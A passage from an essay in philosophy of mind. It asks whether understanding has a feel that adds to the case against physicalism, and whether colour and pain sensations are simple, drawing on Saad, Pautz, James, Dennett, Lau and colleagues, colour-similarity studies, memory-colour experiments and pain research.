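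Saad then considers a better argument against the ability reply. Someone who learns what red is like can afterwards notice that a red circle and a red triangle match in color, and can imagine almost any object as red. Knowing the feel of understanding seems to bring few such abilities, because that feel is so elusive. Saad says he cannot detect any difference between the feel of "plus" meaning plus and the feel of "minus" meaning minus. If knowing what an experience is like were just a matter of having such abilities, it would be hard to say what knowing the feel of "plus" consists of.

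But he decides that this is no real advantage either, because the ability reply already fails for colour. Suppose Mary has experienced red before and has all the relevant abilities, but does not know that tomatoes produce this experience. When she sees one, she learns that they do, and this is plainly a fact.

Saad's point about "minus" poses a problem for Goff's original argument. Plus and quus agree on every sum the man has ever done, while plus and minus hardly ever agree. If a philosopher who believes in the feel of understanding cannot use it to tell plus from minus, there is little reason to think that Mary could use it to tell plus from quus.

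### Phenomenal concepts

Saad thinks that understanding does help against three other replies to the colour argument. The most popular is a form of the old-fact reply that appeals to phenomenal concepts, the special concepts people have of their own experiences. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* describes several versions. Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts to the concept someone has of a cactus they can recognise as "one of those" without knowing anything else about it. Other philosophers compare them to "now", since a person could know the whole history of the world and still not know what time it is. David Papineau suggests that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to, roughly as quotation marks contain a word.

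As Carruthers and Veillet saw, the reply works only if concepts do not raise a puzzle of their own. Saad argues that they probably do if thinking has a feel. In that case, Mary's conscious judgment that tomatoes cause experiences of red has a feel, which is plausibly part of what makes her concept of the experience the concept it is. So the physicalist has to explain this feel as well. The natural response is that it seems non-physical only because people have another special concept for the feel of judging. But that concept presumably has a feel of its own, which the physicalist also has to explain.

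The difficulty recurs only if the feel is part of the concept. A liberal could hold that the feel merely accompanies the concept, and then a physicalist could explain the concept first and use it to account for our puzzlement about the feel. Saad also grants that his argument has little force against physicalists who use phenomenal concepts only to show that their view is consistent with the explanatory gap.

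Chalmers, who rejects the phenomenal-concepts reply even for colour, asks whether we can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person whose concepts lack the special feature that the reply attributes to ours. If we can, the feature leaves an explanatory gap of its own. If we can't, zombies would have the feature too, so it cannot explain how we know something about experience that zombies do not. Saad dismissed one supposed advantage of understanding because the ability reply had already failed for colour. By the same reasoning, Saad's argument about phenomenal concepts adds little for anyone Chalmers has convinced.

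### Putting the missing quality into the world

The other two replies are that we underestimate what Mary would know if she knew all the physical facts. Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, point out that physics describes only what things do. A physicist can say which particles an electron attracts and which it repels, but not what the electron is like in itself. Russellian monists think that this behaviour must have underlying properties, which they call quiddities, and that quiddities in the brain ground the qualities we experience, such as blueness. When we imagine Mary in her room, we imagine her learning ordinary physics, which leaves out the quiddities. If she knew about them as well, she might know what red is like before she saw it.

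Edenic realists hold that objects really are coloured just as they appear, although scientists do not describe these colours. On this view, Mary's lessons left out the redness of the tomato, and we expect her to learn something when she leaves the room because we wrongly imagine a world without such qualities.

Saad finds both replies intelligible for colour, because we can easily imagine redness spread over a tomato. To follow the Russellian monist, we then imagine a quality of that sort inside a brain. It is much less clear what it would be for an object in the world to have the addition function on it, or hope, or the feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical. If we cannot imagine these on objects, we cannot imagine moving them into the brain either. Saad claims only that these two replies cannot explain away what Mary learns about understanding, not that his fellow dualists can explain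 how understanding fits into the physical world.

This seems right about "plus", but less clearly so about chairs. We take being a chair to be a property of the object in the kitchen, just as its redness is. An Edenic realist could therefore say that Mary's lessons left out both. Pain also weakens the comparison. Saad remarks in a note that it raises a similar problem for theories that place sensory qualities outside the mind. Nobody thinks the hurt of a burn is in a hot stove before anyone touches it. So part of what Saad attributes to understanding is due to a peculiarity of colour, and he could have made much the same point with a simple pain.

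### The palette problem

Russellian monists have a further difficulty, which philosophers call the palette problem. They must explain the enormous variety of people's experiences with only a few kinds of quiddities.

Saad argues that understanding deepens the puzzle. Scientists can arrange colours in a simple space with a few dimensions, so someone who had explained the known shades of blue in terms of quiddities could probably extend the explanation to a new shade. Nobody has a comparable arrangement for states such as grasping a proof, wondering whether it will rain or finding a sentence confusing, and nobody knows how to extend an explanation of colours to them. A Russellian monist who accepts that these states have a feel may need a long, unsystematic list of principles to explain them all. However, some sensations are also hard to arrange, and McClelland's example of smells suggests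 that colour is unusually easy.

Dualists have to explain the same variety with laws that connect brain states to experiences. Saad considers their problem less pressing, because they do not have to solve it with quiddities. Pautz, in an earlier chapter, is more worried about such laws. He criticizes liberals who hold that the feel of a thought determines its meaning. If they identify this feel with some function of the brain, they are left with the usual physicalist theories of meaning and their problems, including quus. If they treat it as basic, they need a law linking one brain state to thinking that two plus two is four, another linking a different state to thinking that there is a picture on the wall, and so on. Pautz admits that his own view needs basic laws for sensations, but he hopes that a handful will be enough. So the variety that Saad uses against Russellian monists also makes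 dualism more complicated.

In *Conscious thought and the cognitive fine-tuning problem*, Goff (2017) raises another problem for those liberals who hold that a conscious thought simply is the feel of thinking it. They must explain why three kinds of fact usually fit together rationally: how a person's thoughts feel, what their sensations are like, and how their states function. For example, someone who has the feel of thinking that the milk has run out has probably just seen an empty carton, and will probably go and buy more. Goff considers whether God arranges this, whether some laws of nature involve value, or whether people have a basic capacity to respond to reasons. He finds all three wildly at odds with naturalism. An experience of redness on its own does not raise this problem, so the problem gives some support to the idea that understanding deepens the puzzle. But it is also a reason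 to doubt the theory of thought that leads to it.

### Whether sensation already settles what we mean

Saad argues that *if* liberalism is true, the case for dualism is stronger. A reader who is unsure about liberalism should discount the extra support accordingly, and a convinced physicalist might treat the argument as a reason to become a conservative, though Saad does not recommend this. He also grants that sensory experiences tend to be more vivid and less elusive, and that hardly anyone disputes their existence. For these reasons, colour remains the better opening example in an argument against physicalism, and Saad recommends understanding as an additional one.

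Pautz doubts that understanding adds anything. He believes that what people think depends entirely on their sensory experience together with functional facts, including their connections with their surroundings. Saad's Mary knows roughly these facts from the start. Pautz borrows his answer to the quus problem from David Lewis, who holds that a person has whatever beliefs the best interpretation assigns them. The best interpretation makes good sense of their behaviour and gives them beliefs that are reasonable in light of their evidence. Plus is a more natural operation than quus, and it is generally more reasonable to have beliefs about natural things than about strange, gerrymandered ones, so the best interpretation is that the man means plus.

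Kripke's sceptic had already rejected the suggestion that plus is the simplest hypothesis about what you meant. Lewis's answer is different because, on his theory, naturalness is part of what it is to mean plus, not just evidence that you meant it. But his answer is unfinished because nobody has said exactly what makes one interpretation better than another, as Pautz concedes.

Someone could also hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact with no feel. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptic calls this move desperate because it is mysterious how a finite state of a finite mind could already contain the answers to infinitely many sums. Giving the state a feel does not help, since it is just as mysterious how a momentary feeling could contain them.

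Pautz also describes cases in which the supposed feel of a thought occurs without the matching meaning. Elmer sees a rabbit and says "There's a rabbit." If the feel of thinking about rabbits is distinct from everything sensory and functional, someone could match Elmer in all those respects but have the feel of thinking about undetached rabbit parts instead. This duplicate would look at the whole animal and insist that he was thinking about it. If the feel determined the meaning, he would be wrong, which Pautz finds absurd. In another case, a baby briefly has the feel that goes with believing that two plus two is four, but it cannot count and so does not believe this. Siewert replies that this feel occurs only along with many others, so a baby could not have it in isolation. Pautz asks why that should be so if the feel is a separate thing.

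These cases count against Goff's version, which relies on a felt meaning, but they do not refute Saad's, which requires only that understanding has some feel. Pautz has a different argument against that claim. In his example, you hear a friend say "Let's go to the bar later", picture the local bar and ask what time. Pautz says he can easily imagine a life like his own without any sounds. But when he tries to remove only the feel of understanding and keep the sounds, the picture, the emotions and the question about the time, he cannot imagine any difference. Strawson suggested to him that he would be very bored. Pautz answers that he would not, since he would have all the same feelings as before.

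This is nearly the same case as McClelland's partial zombie, which McClelland thought he could imagine. Perhaps Pautz fails to imagine it because the feel of understanding is so elusive, or perhaps McClelland imagined a small sensory change without noticing.

Pautz thinks that sensory experience cannot be reduced to anything physical. He also thinks that a zombie would have no determinate beliefs, because it would have no experience to serve as evidence, and so nothing would make one interpretation of it more reasonable than another. On his view, the quus example does reveal something about consciousness, since nobody could definitely mean plus without being conscious. But the experiences that meaning requires are sensory ones, such as seeing two marbles beside two others. Understanding would then be puzzling only because it depends on sensation, so a philosopher who concentrated on seeing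 and hearing would not be leaving out a separate part of the hard problem.

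## Whether the sensation of red is simple

Pautz explains thought in terms of sensory experience. According to the subtraction argument, if we took recognition and memory away from the sight of a red chair, the redness would remain. Both positions are easiest to accept if a person can experience red without comparing it with anything or drawing on memory, which several writers deny. If these writers are right, seeing a chair's redness is more like recognising the chair than the usual examples suggest. Redness could still be simple in the sense that we find no parts in it, even if the way it looks depends on memory.

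### James on sensations that never come alone

The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), complained that most books on the mind began with sensations, as the simplest mental facts, and built everything else out of them. "No one ever had a simple sensation by itself," he wrote. He argued that from birth we are conscious of many things and relations at once, and that we isolate the red of a chair only by attending hard to it. James therefore began with the whole stream of thought. If sensations later proved to be among its elements, he said, psychologists would have lost nothing by waiting.

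Redness could still be an element. Sodium is an element even though it never occurs pure in nature and chemists have to work to isolate it. James is also more cautious in his second volume, where he denies only that there are pure sensations "after the first days of life". Perhaps newborn babies have them, but no adult remembers having them, so this possibility is little help to a philosopher who asks readers to concentrate on the redness of a tomato.

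James also attacked Locke's idea that the mind contains simple elements that stay the same each time they occur. He thought that when we see the same grass twice, the grass is the same but the sensation of green is not. The lawn outside his window looked equally green in sun and shade, yet a painter would have to make one part dark brown and another bright yellow. He also cited a calculation by the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz that the marble in a painting of a moonlit building, viewed in daylight, is ten to twenty thousand times brighter than real marble in moonlight. We don't notice, because we attend to a thing's brightness relative to its surroundings.

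James added that a colour looks different depending on which colour came before it, and that a brain never returns to exactly the same state. He inferred that no sensation ever recurs exactly. This assumes that every change in the brain, however small, changes what the person feels, and he gave little reason to believe that. The lawn is a better example because it suggests that what we take for a plain sensation of green often includes what we know about grass. But James called the brown and the yellow the grass's "real sensational effect", so he seems to have believed that the painter could find a sensation underneath that knowledge.

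### The work behind the word "orange"

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought redness seems simple only because we know nothing about how we come to see it. In Web of Stories' *The fuzziness of qualia*, part of a 2011 interview, he gives the example of a person who sees something orange and says "orange". They remember saying the word but have no idea how their brain arrived at it, so the colour seems to have led straight to the word. In the next part, *Accounting for qualia with complicated processes*, Minsky guesses that there are 10 or 20 layers of processing in between, and perhaps as many as 100 separate processes. He compares people who believe in qualia to the Greek philosophers who explained matter by earth, air, water and fire and got no further.

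Minsky's main evidence came from Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, who also studied colour vision. As Minsky tells it, Land found that people who see only two coloured regions often cannot settle what the colours are. They can judge only the difference between the two, and the colours may seem to keep changing. In many cases a definite colour appears only when a third region, of another colour, meets the other two. Minsky concluded that qualia are not absolute.

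On this account, Land's demonstrations show that the colour a patch seems to have depends on its surroundings. They don't involve memory, because everything the person compares is in view at once. They also don't show that the resulting experience is complicated. The patch may look simply red even though its apparent colour depends on its surroundings, just as a pure tone has no parts even though a synthesiser needs a great deal of circuitry to produce it.

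Minsky's explanation also applies to abilities that few people find deeply mysterious. We have just as little idea how we recognise a chair at a glance, for example. Hidden processing may be part of why redness seems inexplicable, but something else must explain why redness seems more mysterious than recognising a chair. The reason may be that red, as mentioned earlier, has no parts to describe.

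### Two coffee tasters

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) asks whether we can separate a taste from our memories of earlier tastes. He imagines two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the coffee's flavour the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says that it tastes just as it always did but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but that the coffee tastes different to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his perceptual system for taste.

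Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice, and Sanborn may be misremembering how the coffee used to taste. Neither can compare the two tastes directly, because the old one survives only in memory, which may also have changed. Blind tastings would help a little. If Chase could not recognise the same coffee after a few minutes, we could not trust his comparison across six years. But no such test can separate how the coffee tastes to him from how he reacts to it.

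Dennett then supposes that a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase slowly adapts, until he calls sugar sweet again and no longer wants gravy on his ice cream. Scientists discover that the adaptation took place where his brain compares new tastes with remembered ones. Two accounts of Chase would fit this discovery:

- Sugar still tastes salty to him, but his memory of how sugar used to taste has changed to match, so he notices nothing wrong.
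- The comparison with memory comes before the taste and helps to produce it, so sugar really does taste sweet to him again.

Dennett argues that facts about Chase's brain could not settle which of these accounts is true, and that Chase could not tell either. Similarly, a man who wakes up to find that the grass looks red cannot tell whether a surgeon has rewired the nerves from his eyes or altered his memory of what green looked like. Dennett takes this as a reason to give up on qualia altogether.

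That goes further than the story allows. Chase may be unsure how the coffee tasted six years ago and still know how it tastes now. Dennett replies that claiming such knowledge is pointless if nothing follows from it. But something does seem to follow, since Chase can use it to tell this sip from a sip of tea. Dennett could answer, correctly, that even this takes a few seconds of memory. The story shows that we cannot assume the taste comes before the comparison.

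### Redness as a place among the colours

In *The mnemonic basis of subjective experience* (2022), Hakwan Lau, Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming propose something like the second account of Chase for all sensations. People who try to say what red is like usually compare it to other colours, saying that it is rather like orange, less like purple and nothing like white. Lau and colleagues suggest that if you could state exactly how similar seeing red is to every other experience you could have, you would have said all there is to say about how it feels.

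Explaining the feel of red by its similarity to the feel of orange sounds circular, because the feel of orange needs explaining too. The account avoids the circle by defining the similarity of two colours as how much trouble a person has telling them apart. Scarlet and crimson are close together because people confuse them more easily than they confuse either with blue. Nobody with ordinary sight confuses a clear red with green or blue, so researchers have to measure these longer distances by adding up many small steps or asking people to rate the similarity.

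Suppose that someone rates four colours on a scale from 0, not at all alike, to 10, the same. These numbers are invented:

| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Orange | 7 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Green | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

On this theory, the top row describes what red is like for this person, and the description would be complete if the table had a column for every possible experience, including sounds and smells. Nothing in the row is about red alone, so if the person's experience of orange were different enough to change the 7 to a 4, the feel of red would be different too.

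Memory comes in because the person has to have some grasp of the whole table while looking at a single colour. Lau and colleagues think it works roughly like this:

1. Similar colours excite overlapping groups of cells in the visual areas of the brain. Scarlet and crimson share many cells, while blue excites a rather different set.
2. From infancy onwards, other areas, mainly at the front of the brain, learn how these groups of cells overlap.
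3. When a signal arrives from the visual areas, the brain automatically judges whether it comes from the outside world, from imagination or from random noise. This determines whether the person has an experience of seeing something.
4. The signal's place in the learned arrangement determines what the experience is like.

Lau and colleagues hold that even plain red depends on implicit memory, the kind involved in knowing how to ride a bicycle. A person looking at a tomato does not have to recall oranges and limes. Explicit memories, such as facts and past events, matter more for complicated experiences like the taste of steamed fish with soy sauce, and for emotions, which LeDoux explains in a similar way. By contrast, Lau and colleagues describe the mantis shrimp's visual system as merely registering each colour as present or absent. For an animal like that, red would be no more similar to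 purple than to green.

Lau and colleagues present much of this as a hypothesis, and there is little direct evidence for it. In one experiment they cite, people imagined moving from one mixture of two odours to another, and an area at the front of the brain showed a pattern of activity like the one animals use to keep track of where they are. So a brain can apparently treat smells as places on a map. But the participants had practised navigating this map, and nobody knows whether brains do the same when people simply smell something. Lau and colleagues suggest altering the activity and asking people whether their experience changes, which would be a much better test.

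A rival view is that no memory is needed, because the visual areas already contain the arrangement in how their cells overlap. Lau and colleagues object that these areas also respond to images that people do not consciously see. This suggests that consciousness requires something more, but it does not show that this additional factor determines how red looks. They also argue that reading the arrangement off the visual areas would take attention and effort, whereas we know what red is like without trying. This second objection is more relevant, but it assumes that knowing what red is like is a further step after seeing it.

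If the theory is right, Jackson's story about Mary needs a small correction. Jackson supposed that she would know what it is like to see red as soon as she saw a tomato. But a person who has seen only black, white and grey has not learned how the colours are related, so her first tomato might not look to her as it looks to us. She might have to see many other colours first.

The theory also makes redness less special. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) describes research that defines the "redness of red" by its relations to other colours, and notes that one could describe experiences of objects in the same way. Seeing a chair would then be closer to seeing a stool than to seeing a lamp. A conservative could accept this by treating the similarities as similarities of shape, but a liberal could also include similarities of kind, which would place redness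 and the look of a chair in different parts of one arrangement.

### Comparing one person's colours with another's

If the feel of a colour consists in its relations, researchers can compare two people's experiences by comparing their tables. The obvious way is to check whether both people give each pair of colours, such as red and orange, a similar score. A 2024 conference version of *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out that this assumes from the start that your experience of a red thing corresponds to my experience of it, which rules out the possibility that my red is your blue.

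This research group instead removes the names. Suppose a second person has filled in the table above, and we have the scores but not the labels. There are 24 ways to match the four unlabelled colours to ours. Only one pair scores 7, so those two must be red and orange, and the pair that scores 5 must be green and blue. One member of the first pair has remaining scores of 1 and 2, so it is red, and the colour with which it scores 2 is blue. We have now identified all four colours using only the relations between them.

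Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with 93 colours, which make 4,278 pairs. There are far too many possible matches to check one by one, so a computer searched for the match that best preserved the similarities. The researchers could align the structures of people with typical colour vision without using labels. Their results suggest that the structures of colour-blind people are different, so the method does not seem to find everyone alike.

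In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) compared children's and adults' judgements of colour similarity on a four-point scale. They found broadly similar structures and attributed the small differences, such as in how people separate warm colours from cool ones, to development. In Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Moriguchi calls the study a new way to investigate young children's conscious experience scientifically.

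The small differences between ages may not be real. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything*, took the adults' answers from the same study and added random errors to imitate children. Their simulated three-year-olds answered at random 20% of the time and their twelve-year-olds 5% of the time, with some extra variation in every rating. This reproduced the differences between ages, because the scale has ends. If most people give red and blue a rating close to 1, the lowest, a careless child can err much further upwards than downwards, so the average rises. Children may therefore see colours even more like adults do than Moriguchi and colleagues thought.

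Bosten and Franklin also deny that such studies are about qualia in particular. Basic colour signals of the kind that begin in the eye can predict similarity ratings quite well, and a change at any stage between the eye and the cortex could alter those ratings. This is also a problem for Lau and colleagues, because if the arrangement of colours follows from how eyes work, ratings that match it are no evidence that memory affects how red looks.

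Having the arrangement also does not seem to be enough for having the experience. A critic of this research observes in IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that language models can estimate how similar two colours are from their computer codes. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) found in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* that the models' similarity structures correspond to humans'. Lau and colleagues can accept this, because on their theory the arrangement settles only what an experience is like. Whether there is any experience depends on a separate mechanism that detects whether a signal comes from the world. But anyone hoping to explain consciousness by similarities alone would have to either say that these models see colours or find something else that the models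 lack.

A table with one score for each pair may also be too simple. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (2025) says experiments have repeatedly found that people judge colours, faces and objects to be more or less alike depending on which comes first. Red followed by orange might score 7, and orange followed by red only 6. The distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions, so the map would need some modification. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026) proposes to measure separately a part of the structure that everyone should share and a learned part that should vary from person to person, perhaps less among people with the same language or culture. This would be a useful way to find out how much experience contributes, but the study is only planned and has no results yet.

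### Whether the colours could still be swapped

The oldest objection to theories of this kind is the inverted spectrum. If the relations among colours are symmetrical, one could swap the colours without changing any of those relations, so the relations cannot determine what red is like.

For example, suppose red and blue scored 3 in the table instead of 2. Red would then score 7, 3 and 1 with the other colours, and so would orange. If we took away the labels, two matches would fit equally well, the correct one and one that swaps red with orange and green with blue. Two people could differ in this way and fill in identical tables. A more serious problem for the theory is that a single person with this table can tell red from orange, and so presumably experiences them differently, although both have the same set of scores. To say what the difference is, we would have to mention which colours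 the scores are with, and that brings back the qualities the scores were meant to replace.

Defenders of the theory can reply by pointing to the asymmetries in human colour experience mentioned earlier, such as the greater lightness of vivid yellows. In the original table, the difference between a 2 and a 3 was enough to rule out the swap. The study by Kawakita and colleagues supports this reply, though it was not designed to test it. If the 93 colours could change places and leave their similarities nearly the same, a computer matching people's similarity structures without labels would often pair the wrong colours. The computer was able to align the structures, which suggests that human colour experience is asymmetrical enough to distinguish each region of colours by its similarities to the others.

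The reply works for swaps among our own colours but is less effective against Block's point that a creature with perfectly symmetrical colour experience would be enough to raise the problem. Even an asymmetrical set of relations could hold among other qualities. Someone's colour experiences might all be unlike ours, in ways we cannot picture, yet resemble and differ from one another exactly as ours do. A label-free comparison would match this person's red with ours, and the critic will say that it missed the only difference that mattered.

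Lau and colleagues have some defence, because their arrangement includes every kind of experience. People can compare the intensity of a light with that of a sound, and a troubled face may seem more like thunder than like a gentle touch. Anyone who replaced the colours would have to preserve all these relations too. But the critic can imagine replacing everything at once. A defender must then say that the two people do not differ, because an experience is nothing more than its place in the arrangement. People who find inverted spectra easy to imagine will not believe this, and comparing tables cannot change their minds, since both sides expect the tables to be the same.

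The evidence fits the view that red's relations to the other colours are enough to identify it, but leaves open whether those relations make red what it is. Relations can identify a thing without making it what it is, as an address identifies a house.

### The grey banana

Memory might also affect how we see colour through what we know about particular things. The physiologist Ewald Hering used the term memory colour for the colour we expect a familiar object to have, such as yellow for a banana. This differs from the implicit memory in Lau and colleagues' theory, which concerns how yellow is related to orange and green rather than which objects are yellow.

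In 2006 Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colour of a picture of a banana until it looked grey. People went too far and made the banana slightly blue. The researchers proposed that a truly grey banana looks faintly yellow to anyone who knows that bananas are yellow, so people add some blue to cancel it. If so, recognising the banana changes a low-level property of the experience, its colour.

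Critics reply that the banana looks grey and that only people's judgment is mistaken. Someone who expects a banana to be yellow may decide that this one must still be a bit yellow, and correct for a tint they do not see. The critics point out that people readily say that a grey banana matches a grey patch and not a yellow one, which is hard to explain if the banana looks yellowish to them. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that confusing what people see with what they judge or attend to undermines experiments meant to show that knowledge changes perception.

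Brain scans offer some support to the other side. In 2013, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels reported detecting signs of a banana's usual yellow in the activity of visual areas while participants looked at grey pictures of bananas. This makes it less likely that the whole effect is a late judgment. But visual areas also become active when people imagine things, so the participants may only have been imagining yellow.

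### A yellow banana against a blue one

*Memory color influences conscious object perception*, published by Plikat, Grassi and colleagues in September 2026, reports an experiment that tries to avoid the problem of judgment. The experiment used binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye receives a different picture. The person usually sees one picture for a few seconds, then the other, and so on, rather than a mixture of the two, although nothing on the screen changes.

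Each of the 24 participants looked through a set of mirrors that showed one eye an object in its usual colour and the other eye the same object in the opposite colour, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. Of the 12 objects, three were usually red, three green, three yellow and three blue. The researchers always paired red with green and yellow with blue. They used the same shades throughout, so a tomato in its usual colour and a lettuce in its unusual one were the same red. They also matched the pictures for brightness. Participants held down one key while they saw the object in its usual colour, another while they saw it in the unusual one, and neither while they saw a mixture of the two.

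In one part of the experiment, a trial ended as soon as someone reported a colour, or after five seconds. In the other, the rivalry lasted 90 seconds. The usual colour had an advantage in both parts. The table gives the size of the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by how much the participants vary. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What Plikat and colleagues measured | Effect size (*d*) |
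|---|---|
| Which colour people saw first | 0.80 |
| First colour, yellow and blue objects only | 1.00 |
| First colour, red and green objects only | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Total time for which people saw each colour | 0.88 |
| How long each colour typically lasted before a switch | 0.74 |

The effect would seem smaller to a participant than these figures suggest, because people still quite often saw a blue banana rather than a yellow one. Going by the averages, people saw a given colour first about 13 percentage points more often when it was the object's usual colour, and saw it for about 7 or 8 percentage points more of the time they reported.

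To check whether some colours were stronger than others, the researchers repeated the procedure with coloured stripes, and with a mug, a toy brick and a thread spool, which have no usual colour. Red tended to prevail over green, but neither yellow nor blue had an advantage. A general preference for red cannot explain the main result, because red was the usual colour of some objects and the unusual colour of others.

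The most serious weakness is that 10 of the 24 participants knew what the experiment was about. They were Plikat and nine students from a university seminar. During rivalry the picture is often mixed or changing, and someone who expects the yellow banana to dominate may press its key a little sooner. The choice of keys adds to this worry, because participants had to report whether a colour was the usual one and so had to keep the object's usual colour in mind. Reporting "yellow" or "blue" would have been safer. Plikat and colleagues see no reason why such a bias should favour the usual colour, but they recommend future experiments in which participants don't have to report anything.

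Attention could also explain the result, because people tend to see whichever picture they attend to. The researchers think this unlikely, since objects in the wrong colour usually attract more attention, which would have helped the blue banana. Their answer is reasonable, but some earlier rivalry experiments found that the unexpected picture won, so expectation does not always have the same effect.

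Even if the experiment worked as the researchers think, it measured which colour people saw, not how that colour looked. They acknowledge that yellow may look exactly the same to a participant on a banana as on an object that is usually blue, and merely appear more often on the banana. The experiment therefore does not settle the dispute about the grey banana, but it does suggest that an object's usual colour affects which of two colours reaches consciousness.

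It is also unclear what kind of memory is involved. A participant may be using the knowledge that bananas are yellow, which involves the concept of a banana. Or years of looking at bananas may have linked their shape to yellow within the visual system, much as Burnston and Sacchi think that vision can learn the pattern of a pine without any concept. Plikat and colleagues say that neither their experiment nor any earlier one can distinguish between these explanations.

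If critics are wrong to attribute the grey banana effect to judgment, memory would change how the banana looks, and the effect would be stronger evidence against the simplicity of colour. But a little yellow paint could produce the same faint yellow. Tye could say, as he does about understanding French, that the influence is causal. Memory would help determine which colour a person experiences, but the yellow itself could still be simple. To show that it is not, researchers would need evidence for the bolder claim of Lau and colleagues, that a person who had not learned how yellow is related to the other colours could not experience yellow as we do.

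## Whether pain is simple

Pain is the other standard example of a simple sensation, but unlike colour, it is unpleasant. Levine used pain to introduce the explanatory gap, and Díaz expected pain to puzzle people more than colour does. If pain has several parts, philosophers who use it as an example need to say which part they find hard to explain.

Researchers usually distinguish two sides of pain, as Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey did in 1968. The sensory side includes where the pain is, how intense it is, and whether it burns, pricks or aches. The affective side is how unpleasant it is, together with the urge to make it stop. For example, a heart attack and heartburn may feel similar in intensity and quality but upset people to very different degrees (Hofbauer, *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Pain Perception and Its Alteration by Conscious State*, 2002).

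The sensory side of pain can itself have parts. Fast nerve fibres produce a sharp, pricking pain, and slower ones produce a dull ache shortly afterwards. If researchers block the slower fibres, only the sharp pain remains. But neither the prick nor the ache seems to have parts that a person could pick out.

More intense pain is usually also more unpleasant, so it is hard to tell by introspection whether intensity and unpleasantness are really two things.

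### Changing unpleasantness by hypnosis

In the 1990s Pierre Rainville and colleagues tried to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing its intensity. Rainville describes the method in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*. Participants put a hand in water at between 45 and 47.5°C for one minute. The researchers adjusted the temperature so that each person rated the pain between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then hypnotised the participants and told them they would still feel the burning and pricking, but would find it more agreeable than they expected, and that comfort would spread from the hand through the whole body. At other times they suggested the opposite.

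The team first tested groups of 20 to 24 people. The suggestions changed people's ratings of how unpleasant the pain was, while their ratings of its intensity changed very little. The effect was larger in people who were easier to hypnotise. The researchers then scanned eight of the participants to measure blood flow in their brains. According to *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), activity changed in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the front of the brain, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and pain from the body.

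Hofbauer, working with Rainville and others, then tried suggestions about intensity, such as that people could turn down their sensation as if with a dial. The ten people they scanned changed their ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness, and the two were closely correlated (*r* = 0.81). This time the clearest difference was in the primary somatosensory cortex, where the test statistic was 2.91, above the 2.5 that the researchers required. In the anterior cingulate it was only 1.43.

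| | Suggestions about unpleasantness | Suggestions about intensity |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 8 | 10 |
| Ratings that changed | Unpleasantness | Intensity and unpleasantness |
| Region with a significant change | Anterior cingulate | Primary somatosensory |

Hofbauer concludes that the two regions contribute differently to pain. The results only partly fit this conclusion, because unpleasantness also changed in the second experiment, so activity in the anterior cingulate should have changed too if it tracks unpleasantness. Hofbauer suggests that unpleasantness may depend on other regions when it changes only because the intensity has changed. This is possible, but he proposed it to explain a result he already had, and the groups of eight and ten people were very small.

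The ratings matter more than the brain regions for deciding whether pain has two sides. Rainville chose the eight people partly because their ratings of unpleasantness had changed the most and their ratings of intensity the least, so the experiment shows only what some people can do under hypnosis. Some may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, though the changes in their brains make this less likely. Since the researchers had suggested a feeling of comfort, perhaps the pain was as unpleasant as ever and people felt something pleasant as well.

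Even if the ratings are accurate, they show only that intensity and unpleasantness can vary separately. The pitch and loudness of a note can also vary separately, but nobody can hear a pitch without loudness. To show that unpleasantness is a separate part of pain, we would need a case where either intensity or unpleasantness occurs without the other.

### Patients who laugh at pinpricks

The best-known candidates are people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that follows brain damage. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928, and there are about 30 reported cases, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the reports. Some patients smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and offer another part of the body for more. A patient in 1937 said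 of a painful stimulus, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues studied six patients who were alert, had no dementia or psychiatric history, and seemed to perceive pain normally. The researchers pricked and pinched them, squeezed their calf muscles, and threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients flinched much less than other people would, or not at all, and some remained cheerful and courteous.

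Three of these patients and five healthy people also received electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, the patients first called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps and the healthy people at 3.9. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few people it could hardly have been. The two groups differed much more in endurance, measured as how much further the shock could rise before they found it intolerable. The patients' average was over 600% greater than that of the healthy people.

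In a 2007 book, the philosopher Nikola Grahek interpreted asymbolia as pain without painfulness. On this view, patients have the sensory side of pain but lack the affective side, so ordinary pain must be a compound of the two.

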